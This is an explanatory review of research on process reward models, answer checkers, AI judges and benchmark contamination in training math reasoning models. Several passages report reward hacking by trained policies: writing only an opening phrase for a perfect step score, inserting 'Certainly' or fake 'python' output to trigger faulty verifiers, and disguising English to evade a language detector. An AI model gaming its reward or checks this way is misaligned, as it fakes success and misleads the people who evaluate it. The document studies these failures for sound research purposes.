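Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested whether two widely used families of process reward models respond to logic or only to its appearance. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, tested at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score.

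They first edited existing solutions, or the questions paired with them, and measured how the reward changed. GPT-4o made the edits, and a second check confirmed that the changes of style had preserved the mathematics. These are the average changes for the two 7-billion-parameter models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| **Style** | | |
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
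| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the wording within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| **Logic** | | |
| Pair the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style had little effect on either model's rewards, as it should. Corrupted logic affected them unevenly, and many corrupted solutions kept a high reward. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as more reliable at detecting a swapped question, but Qwen's reward fell further on average, so the models' relative strengths are less clear. Some edits may also be less damaging than they sound, since an unfounded assumption does not necessarily affect the calculation that follows.

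They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME problems in two runs, each with a different process reward model as the only source of reward. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the runs differed. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which received a perfect minimum score because it contains no mistake.

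The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIME problems are too hard for this policy under almost any reward. In a separate experiment with the same starting model, training on MATH with an answer check also left accuracy on the 2024 AIME at zero. The important result is that the reward rose so much without any lasting gain in accuracy.

To find out what the Skywork model had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the rephrased solutions. Training had therefore raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%, which they attribute to style. The remaining 57% may not reflect better mathematics, because the reward model could also be giving high scores to elaborate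 reasoning that seems sound but is wrong.

In the earlier test, rephrasing lowered Skywork's average reward by only 0.02. That test used a larger version of the reward model, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a reward model that is insensitive to style in ordinary solutions can have stylistic weaknesses that appear only when a policy trains against it.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

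Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on MATH with either an answer check or a process reward model as the sole reward. They multiplied the process reward model's step scores to get one number per solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.11% on GSM8K after training with the answer check and 31.16% after training with the step scores. On MATH-500, it scored 39.8% and 14.2%, respectively.

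The 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly the same on GSM8K with step scores (92.00%) as with the answer check (92.33%). Its size may explain this, but training also updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far the model could change. The collapse also depended on the reward model, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when trained against Math-Shepherd's reward model instead of Qwen's.

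The proposed remedy, VeriGate, uses the process reward model only when every attempt at a problem fails. In these cases, which initially made up 45.6% of the MATH problems for the smaller model, the answer check gives GRPO no training signal. When some attempts succeed and others fail, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO, so step scores can never override a correct answer.

When every attempt fails, the value of step j in solution i is the sum of the scores from that step to the end:

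c_ij = r_ij + r_i,j+1 + … + r_i,S,

where S is the solution's last step. The advantage is c_ij minus the average of all such values in the group, divided by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy gains nothing from a habit that raises all these values for a problem by the same amount or in the same proportion.

The proof does not cover groups in which only some solutions are padded. In a group made up of the wrong three-step solution above and its padded version, the mistaken step has an advantage of −1.45 in the short solution and +0.83 in the padded one, so training would make the mistake more likely in the padded version. The rule for when to use the step scores is therefore an important part of the protection. Adding that rule to the method that multiplies step scores raised GSM8K accuracy from 31.16% to 71.00%, and removing it from VeriGate lowered accuracy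 from 72.10% to 67.7%.

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative improvements over the answer check, across six benchmarks, of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. In percentage points, the average gains are about 3.0 and 1.6, and more than two-thirds of the smaller model's total gain comes from one contest benchmark. On MATH-500, a variant of GRPO that used only the answer check scored 44.4%, compared with 41.6% for VeriGate.

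The case for step scores is stronger on problems where the answer check gives almost no signal. Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model on 2,969 MATH problems that it failed on every attempt after a first round of training. The model scored 20.0% on MATH-500 when trained with the answer check alone, 35.0% with VeriGate and 36.4% with multiplied step scores.

Even so, a policy could hack the multiplied scores. On hard problems, the policy trained on them averaged 0.51 under the Qwen reward model it had trained against, but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's reward model. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 under the same two models, respectively. The two policies were about equally accurate, at under 2%. Wrong solutions with high scores also tended to be longer and have more steps, although multiplying scores should penalise length. The step scores can therefore favour elaborate solutions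 enough to outweigh that penalty.

### Ranking and repeated training

Step scores can be useful for choosing among finished solutions even when they work poorly as a training reward. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in developing R1, which it trained with rule-based rewards. But when the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K chose from 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. The same model later rewarded "Thank you". A policy that has not trained against it rarely writes such responses, and choosing the best of 1,024 shifts the policy by a KL divergence of at most 5.9.

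Ranking candidate solutions with a reward model also has limits. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, accuracy rose with the number of candidates for a 70-billion-parameter reward model but tended to fall for 7-billion-parameter ones. The reward model also became less useful after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, choosing by step scores beat majority voting by 37.3% to 35.1% before reinforcement learning, but majority voting led by 42.3% to 41.1% afterwards. The team concluded that the reward model was no longer good enough for the improved policy. PRIME is designed to prevent this kind of staleness.

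Step scores may also help when a model trains in rounds on its own solutions. In *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024) trained small models to prefer solutions with higher average step scores. Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, scored 31.5% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning, then 38.2%, 42.0% and 44.0% in three rounds of this training. When the researchers judged solutions by their final answers alone, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

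This supports using step scores over several rounds, but the models that supplied the step labels and scores were much stronger than the model being trained. The labels came from continuations by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the scores came from another model of that size. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from these models' knowledge of mathematics rather than from scoring each step.

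## Training on problems that resemble the test (2024–2026)

A self-trained model can gain points on a test even if its verifier is always correct, because its training problems are often very similar to the test problems. The same pool of writers produced GSM8K's training and test problems, and MATH's training and test problems come from the same school competitions. Gains on these tests can therefore reflect familiarity with a type of problem as well as better mathematical ability.

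### Four kinds of resemblance

In the simplest case, a test problem appears word for word in the training data. A model that has memorised the answer will get the problem right even if it couldn't have solved it. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of some type and has memorised the answers to 10% of the test. It scores 64% on the test but 60% on new problems.

Training data can also contain paraphrases of test problems. Developers usually search their data for long stretches of text that match the test, and this search misses paraphrases. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data can still point to the answer after a developer has removed the question.

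A developer can also generate synthetic problems from a benchmark's training set. MetaMathQA, a widely used collection, consists of model-written variations on the GSM8K and MATH training problems. It includes no test problems, but a model trained on it still trains on hundreds of thousands of problems in the test's style.

In the mildest case, a model trains on problems with the same style and answer format as the test. For GSM8K, these are short word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic and have a single number as the answer.

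| Training data | Where the score rises | What would expose the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test problems | Mainly on the copied problems | The same problems with new numbers |
| Paraphrases of test problems | On those problems, and sometimes across the benchmark | A related test in a different style |
| Synthetic variants of the training set | Across the benchmark | A related test in a different style |
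| Practice on style and format | On any test in that style | Giving every model the same practice |

### Many solutions, few problems

Self-training adds new solutions to a fixed set of problems. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each problem per round, so four rounds produce about 1.5 million solutions to the same problems. Each round reinforces whatever works on these problems, including habits that suit their wording, number sizes and typical solution length. Filtering narrows the data further, towards problems the model already solves.

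Adapting to a benchmark's style can raise a model's score on it. This may partly explain why repeated fine-tuning on GSM8K helped Mistral-7B on that test but hurt it on the algebra problems in MATH. The 20-pass experiment by Chen and colleagues showed that repeating the same problems does not by itself raise the test score.

Testing after every round and reporting the best score also overstates accuracy, even with perfectly clean training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) includes repeated use of the same test set in its review of the ways test information can reach a model. Suppose five rounds all have a true accuracy of 30%, and a developer tests each one once on the 30 AIME problems and reports the best score. If the errors are independent, that score will be about 10 points too high on average. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the same practice adds only about 1.5 points.

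### GSM1k: the same test with new problems

In 2024, Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems intended to replace GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new set. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and Scale kept them private. A model that had memorised GSM8K's test problems should do worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

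The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. The writers aimed for the same spread of solution lengths as in GSM8K, and the team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.1 problems in 15 minutes on GSM8K and 4.4 on GSM1k. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both.

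The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points. With tests of this size, chance could explain a drop of up to about 3 points in any one model, but almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on GSM1k. The strongest models of mid-2024, including those from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. The company is unlikely to have filtered its training data more carefully for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think sufficiently strong models learn to solve such problems in general, even if their training data includes some test problems.

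They also measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, which is a rough sign of whether the model had trained on them. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop in score was 0.36, so memorisation probably explains part of the drop. It cannot explain all of it, because the Llemma models showed hardly any drop even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

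One of the most overfitted models was the Mistral-7B policy from *Math-Shepherd*, whose GSM8K accuracy rose to 84.1% with step rewards. It assigned the test problems relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model may have leaked correct lines of reasoning for GSM8K. A simpler explanation is that the policy had already trained on MetaMathQA before reinforcement learning. Either way, part of the 84.1% reflects familiarity with GSM8K, though it is unclear how much of that familiarity came from the step rewards rather than the earlier fine-tuning.

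The GSM1k results are now dated. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the problems by June 2025 at the latest, because they expected that grade-school mathematics would by then be too easy to distinguish new models from one another.

### GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates, with conditions to keep the answers sensible, and filled each template with 50 sets of names and numbers. The solution steps stay the same. A variant of the problem about Beth's cookies might have Omar bake six batches of three dozen for 24 people.

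They tested 25 models, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy on the 100 originals | Accuracy on the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered average accuracy more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of contamination and argued more broadly that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

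The statistics do not support such a broad conclusion. The original score comes from only 100 problems, so at 80% accuracy it has a standard error of 4 points. The paper's main significance test treats that score as exact, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their results would not be significant under a test that allowed for the error. Some of the published scores also look like copying errors. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores on all but one version of the variants, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems.

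In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others. The change in accuracy was significant for only 8 of the 20. They found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. After they corrected for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8. When they asked models to write a short program instead of calculating the answer, larger numbers no longer affected accuracy.

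For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. Their study does not rule out contamination in the remaining models, because 100 templates are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points. The study covers only the older open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems harder by adding one or two conditions. With two extra conditions, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell to 44.8%, while GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1-preview 94.0%. They then fine-tuned Phi-3.5, a small model, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, made from templates that were not in the test. Its accuracy improved slightly on problems with one extra condition but fell on problems with two.

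Another version of the problems adds a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Even o1-preview's accuracy dropped to 77.4%, and GPT-4o's to 63.1%. Familiarity with school problems could explain these errors, since every number matters in most of them. However, a drop on misleading problems is not evidence that a model had memorised the originals.

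*LPDS* (2026), a later robustness test, still uses the templates, with longer lists of names and objects but the same number ranges. Templates can show that a model has memorised an answer, but they are much less useful when it has trained on synthetic data, because a model that has trained on thousands of variants of a problem type will do well on the next one too.

### Giving every model the same practice

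Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, accounted for models' earlier practice on test-like problems by giving them more practice. They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, grouped by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report adding questions and answers to their pretraining data, or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores.

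A newer model may also score higher because it used more computing power. To allow for this, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power.

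On GSM8K, θ was 19.1 percentage points. The team then fine-tuned every model for three passes on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and θ fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points.

To check the method, they created an advantage artificially by training copies of the larger old models for one pass over the practice data. They then compared the copies with the originals.

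| Comparison on GSM8K | Advantage before equal practice | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Old models with practice over the same models without | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

So much fine-tuning might have hidden real differences between the models, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole result because accuracy still rose strongly with computing power afterwards. A better objection is that MetaMathQA comes from GSM8K's own training problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect is due to synthetic variants and how much to ordinary practice.

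The team argues that practice matters more than memorised test problems, but its most direct evidence concerns multiple-choice questions. On two tests, newer models had no advantage when the experimenters scored each possible answer by its probability, but they had a clear advantage when the same questions appeared in a multiple-choice format. Memorised questions would not explain this difference.

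The results suggest that self-training should be judged against a stricter baseline, the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems. A base model may gain many points on GSM8K just by learning what its questions and answers look like, and any training on GSM8K would teach it that. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making such fine-tuning a standard step in benchmark comparisons.

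### Near-duplicates

GSM1k can miss score inflation when training on paraphrases of some test problems also improves accuracy on others of the same type, because a model will then do well on both the original test and GSM1k. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) looked for this effect in programming and logic tests using Olmo 3, an open model with published training data.

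Researchers searched all of Olmo's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, meaning examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem even though the wording differs. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of contest programming problems. They also tested the filters that developers use, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Olmo's reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of about half of a logic-puzzle test, an error that its developers have since fixed.

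Next, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a test and measured accuracy on both halves, as well as on a related test. MuSR consists of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The figures are changes in percentage points:

| Test and training data | Half used in training | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, reworked puzzles | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
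| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworked tasks | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on problems whose copies it had never trained on, but not on the related test. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. The evidence for this is limited because the model was close to guessing on the related test, so a small improvement would have been hard to see. On MBPP, training on exact copies mostly improved results on the copied problems, while training on reworked tasks improved results more widely, including on the related test. Some of the gains may have come from the training solutions, which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written.

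They also tried a smaller share of reworked MuSR puzzles, 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, based on the rate of duplicates they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without those puzzles. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the version trained on clean data got worse.

None of these tests is mathematical, and training on reworked puzzles barely helped on the logic-puzzle test. The MuSR result still matters for self-training on GSM8K, where every training problem is of the same type as the test, compared with 5% of the training examples in this study. The result also means that high scores on unseen GSM8K problems, or on GSM1k, are not enough to show broader mathematical ability.

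### Current practice

Some developers now check whether training problems match test problems in meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The comparison covered shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

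Researchers have also rewritten MATH problems as small programs that produce new numbers for every evaluation. According to the GSM1k paper by Zhang and colleagues, results from one such version suggested substantial contamination on MATH, even among the leading models of the time. They also note that the method is limited because new numbers cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

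New contests avoid this weakness. MathArena, a public evaluation project, tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, before the problems can enter training data. A contest is new to a self-trained model only if the base model, the reward model and any stronger model that labelled the data all finished training before it. Many self-training experiments test Qwen2.5 on the 2024 AIME, which does not meet this standard because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 about seven months after the contest. Qwen models can also complete some MATH-500 problems from their opening words. Even a new contest has few problems, and they may resemble those of earlier years.

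Repeating a question and varying it shows how reliably a model can answer it. A model that scores 97% with one try per question may score lower if it must answer each question correctly five times in a row. If it always fails the same 3% of questions and always solves the rest, it still scores 97%. If it instead has an independent 97% chance on every try, it gets all five right only 86% of the time. Pass@k, by contrast, requires only one correct answer in k tries. Using a close variant of the question for each try also shows whether success depends on the original wording or numbers.

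### When practice is learning

Training on problems that resemble the test can also teach a model some real mathematics, as past papers do for students. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object only to comparing models that have had different amounts of training on the test task, and do not regard the training itself as cheating. Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated, but most of its ability was real. It scored 6 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k, but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

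Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more fundamental objection, that it may not matter much if each improvement is narrow, provided developers can train models on every kind of task people care about. They reply that covering all those tasks would be a different goal from general reasoning, and that developers should say which goal a benchmark score is meant to show progress towards.

The strongest evidence of general ability comes from hard new problems. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The problems are new each year and require full proofs, so a memorised answer or a familiar format would not be enough. AI systems have also solved open research problems, which had no existing solution to copy. Extensive practice on older problems has clearly not prevented the best systems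 from solving new ones. This does not show that every smaller gain reflects general ability. If a 7-billion-parameter model improves by 7 points on GSM8K after training on GSM8K, it still needs to be tested on unfamiliar problems.

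## Answer checkers and AI judges as the reward (2025–2026)

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 (2025) on mathematics with rules that checked final answers, not with a learned reward model. According to Gupta and Joshi, DeepSeek chose rules because they resist hacking, a persistent problem with step-level scores.

Most open reasoning models now train on rewards of this kind. But rules make mistakes too, especially on answers that can be written in many ways. Some developers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that decides whether a solution is correct, usually by comparing its answer with the key.

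### Rules mostly reject, judges mostly accept

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors of three widely used rule-based answer checkers. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems from four mathematics training sets, then used GPT-4o to decide which answers actually matched the key. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's decisions closely matched those of two human annotators.

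All three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of the solutions they accepted were correct. Their recall, the share of correct solutions they accepted, averaged 0.86 to 0.93 over the four sets, so 7% to 14% of correct solutions received no reward. The simplest checker had a recall of only 0.78 on the hardest set.

The answer checker rejected some correct solutions because their answers were written differently from the key. One gave 45° where the key had π/4, and another wrote out a formula that the key gave in combination notation. Recall, the share of correct answers the checker accepted, was lower for stronger models because they solve problems with more complicated answers. Recall fell below 0.6 on general science questions.

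A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers. One configuration in the audit also produced a rare false positive, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the answer in the key was 10,000 or more.

AI judges tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. On MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct solutions and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which in another test accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

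### How random errors weaken the signal

Let a be the verifier's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. Suppose its errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a solution is correct and on nothing else about it. A correct solution then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b.

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If a share p of the solutions is correct, that average is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, and subtracting it leaves

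- for a correct solution: (1 − p)J
- for a wrong solution: −pJ.

A perfect verifier has J = 1. As long as J stays above zero, random errors shrink both figures by the same factor without changing their signs. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size again, but not the sign.) This is the result when 40% of the solutions are correct, using the MATH-500 error rates above and two invented verifiers:

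| Verifier | a | b | J | Average push, correct | Average push, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | +0.54 | −0.36 |
| AI judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually wrong | 60% | 60% | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

At J = 0, the reward carries no information about correctness. This is the case for a verifier that accepts everything (a = 1, b = 0). When J is negative, training makes correct solutions less likely.

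Rad and colleagues, whose analysis Gupta and Joshi summarise, predict that a model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, drifts aimlessly when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. Their programming experiments matched this prediction, although false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. With J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward. The theory doesn't explain why random rewards have raised some models' scores.

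Slower learning can still mean a worse final model. A developer with a fixed budget may stop training before the policy catches up. If training uses a KL penalty, a weaker reward signal moves the policy less far from its starting point before the penalty offsets it, so even longer training may not close the gap.

### The case that an imperfect verifier is good enough

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers 0, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% after training without flips.

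The comparison makes the noisy run look better than it was, because a starting accuracy of 4.82% is implausibly low for this model. Huang and colleagues measured 64.6% on the same test with their own prompt, so much of the 67-point rise probably came from the model learning to give answers in the expected form. Measured from 64.6%, the noisy run achieved about two-thirds of the clean run's gain, though this is a rough estimate because the prompts differed. Tolerance for noise also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped only 30% of the questions (J = 0.4).

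Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, make a more careful case using short programming tasks, where running tests gives a nearly exact reward. They trained Qwen3 8B and, with a set probability (the noise rate), flipped the results of all the attempts in a group together. The final reward was within 1 point of the run without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. At noise rates of 40% and above, it dropped substantially. These differences are uncertain because the validation set had only 90 problems. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than the run without noise to 1.8 points better.

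Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times its value without flips, so it keeps the correct sign as long as f is below one half. Flipping a group in which every attempt failed does no harm, because all the rewards become 1 and every advantage is still zero.

Flipping the rewards of individual solutions independently is more harmful than flipping those of whole groups. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and the verifier independently accepts each with 10% probability, there is a 57% chance that it accepts at least one. If it accepts only one, that solution gets an advantage of +2.65. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the best reward averaged 0.900 without noise, 0.891 when they flipped 10% of groups and 0.864 when they flipped 10% of individual solutions. The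 last figure comes from only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI verifiers that predicted whether a program would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, from a single run each. The small verifier's result is a reason not to assume that training tolerates a real judge's errors as well as it tolerates random flips. They note that their injected noise doesn't represent persistent blind spots, so their conclusion applies to errors that occur at random, regardless of what the policy writes.

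### When the wrong answer is the model's own mistake

Mistakes in an answer key reward the same wrong answer every time, so they are not random in this sense. Earlier researchers had nevertheless reported large gains from training on labels that were supposedly all wrong. They had taken these labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own incorrect answers to competition problems.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) checked 20 of the labels and found 8 correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer, which is the usual fault of rule checkers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro and removed 16.4% of it, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

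Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the cleaned set of wrong labels than when trained on correct labels. Training on the wrong labels did no better than rewarding any solution that put an answer in a box. The trained model's pass@k was below the base model's for every k above 1.

Applying J to a single question helps explain the damage. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts, its most common wrong answer in 40% and other wrong answers in 30%. If the answer key lists that most common wrong answer as correct, the verifier rejects every correct solution, so b is 1. It accepts 40 of every 70 wrong ones, so a is 0.57 and J is −0.57. Training then reinforces a mistake the model already tends to make. The average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the model could reach the wrong answers more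 easily.

If the wrong label is a random number, the model will almost never match it, so a and J are both close to 0. This predicts very little learning in either direction. But Zhu and Kang found that training on random labels lowered accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points compared with the base model, which J alone does not explain.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results with the tolerance for flips by distinguishing random errors from labels that follow the model's own mistakes. The difference in noise rates probably matters too. Wrong labels lowered the average score on five benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. With half the labels wrong, the drop ranged from 3.1 to 7.3 points across several training algorithms. Lv and colleagues had found a 3.8-point drop with flips on 40% of questions, so the two kinds of noise did similar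 damage at moderate rates.

Mistakes by human annotators can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier that systematically rewards a particular word, but it cannot exploit errors that occur at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using long sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact verifier is easy to write for this task, so they could add one chosen fault at a time and measure the true accuracy throughout. Each training step used new problems, which ruled out memorisation.

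They trained two base models for 500 steps with each faulty verifier, then tested them on 500 new sums:

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong solutions | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects solutions with a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
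| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random verifier errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a particular format, the policy stopped using it and then learned normally. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every solution in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

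The systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the policy put it at the start of mostly sound working. It soon earned the full reward for everything it wrote, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote something like a program and then invented its output. Training rewarded this over real arithmetic, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

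To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues calculated a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage, under the exact verifier, of the solutions that contain the trigger. A positive value means that those solutions are better than average. They then used three-word phrases as triggers in 51 further runs, which included these four:

| Phrase | Share of solutions before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
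|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with good work led to a plateau, while those associated with bad work led to collapse if they were common from the start. For example, the policy learned to repeat part of the prompt ("reason step by") instead of solving the problem. When phrases associated with bad work were rarer, the policy tended to drop them before it could exploit them.

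The "python" fault did almost no harm when it worked only half the time, because the policy never exploited it, probably because a correct solution then earned twice as much reward on average as using the fault. When the fault worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it.

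This is why error rates measured before training can be misleading. At the start, few wrong solutions contain the trigger, so a is small and J is well above 0. Once nearly every solution contains it, a is close to 1 and J is close to 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near-miss answers on only one side of the correct value, which halved the accepted range. The initial error rate was lower but the result was worse, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the policy learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

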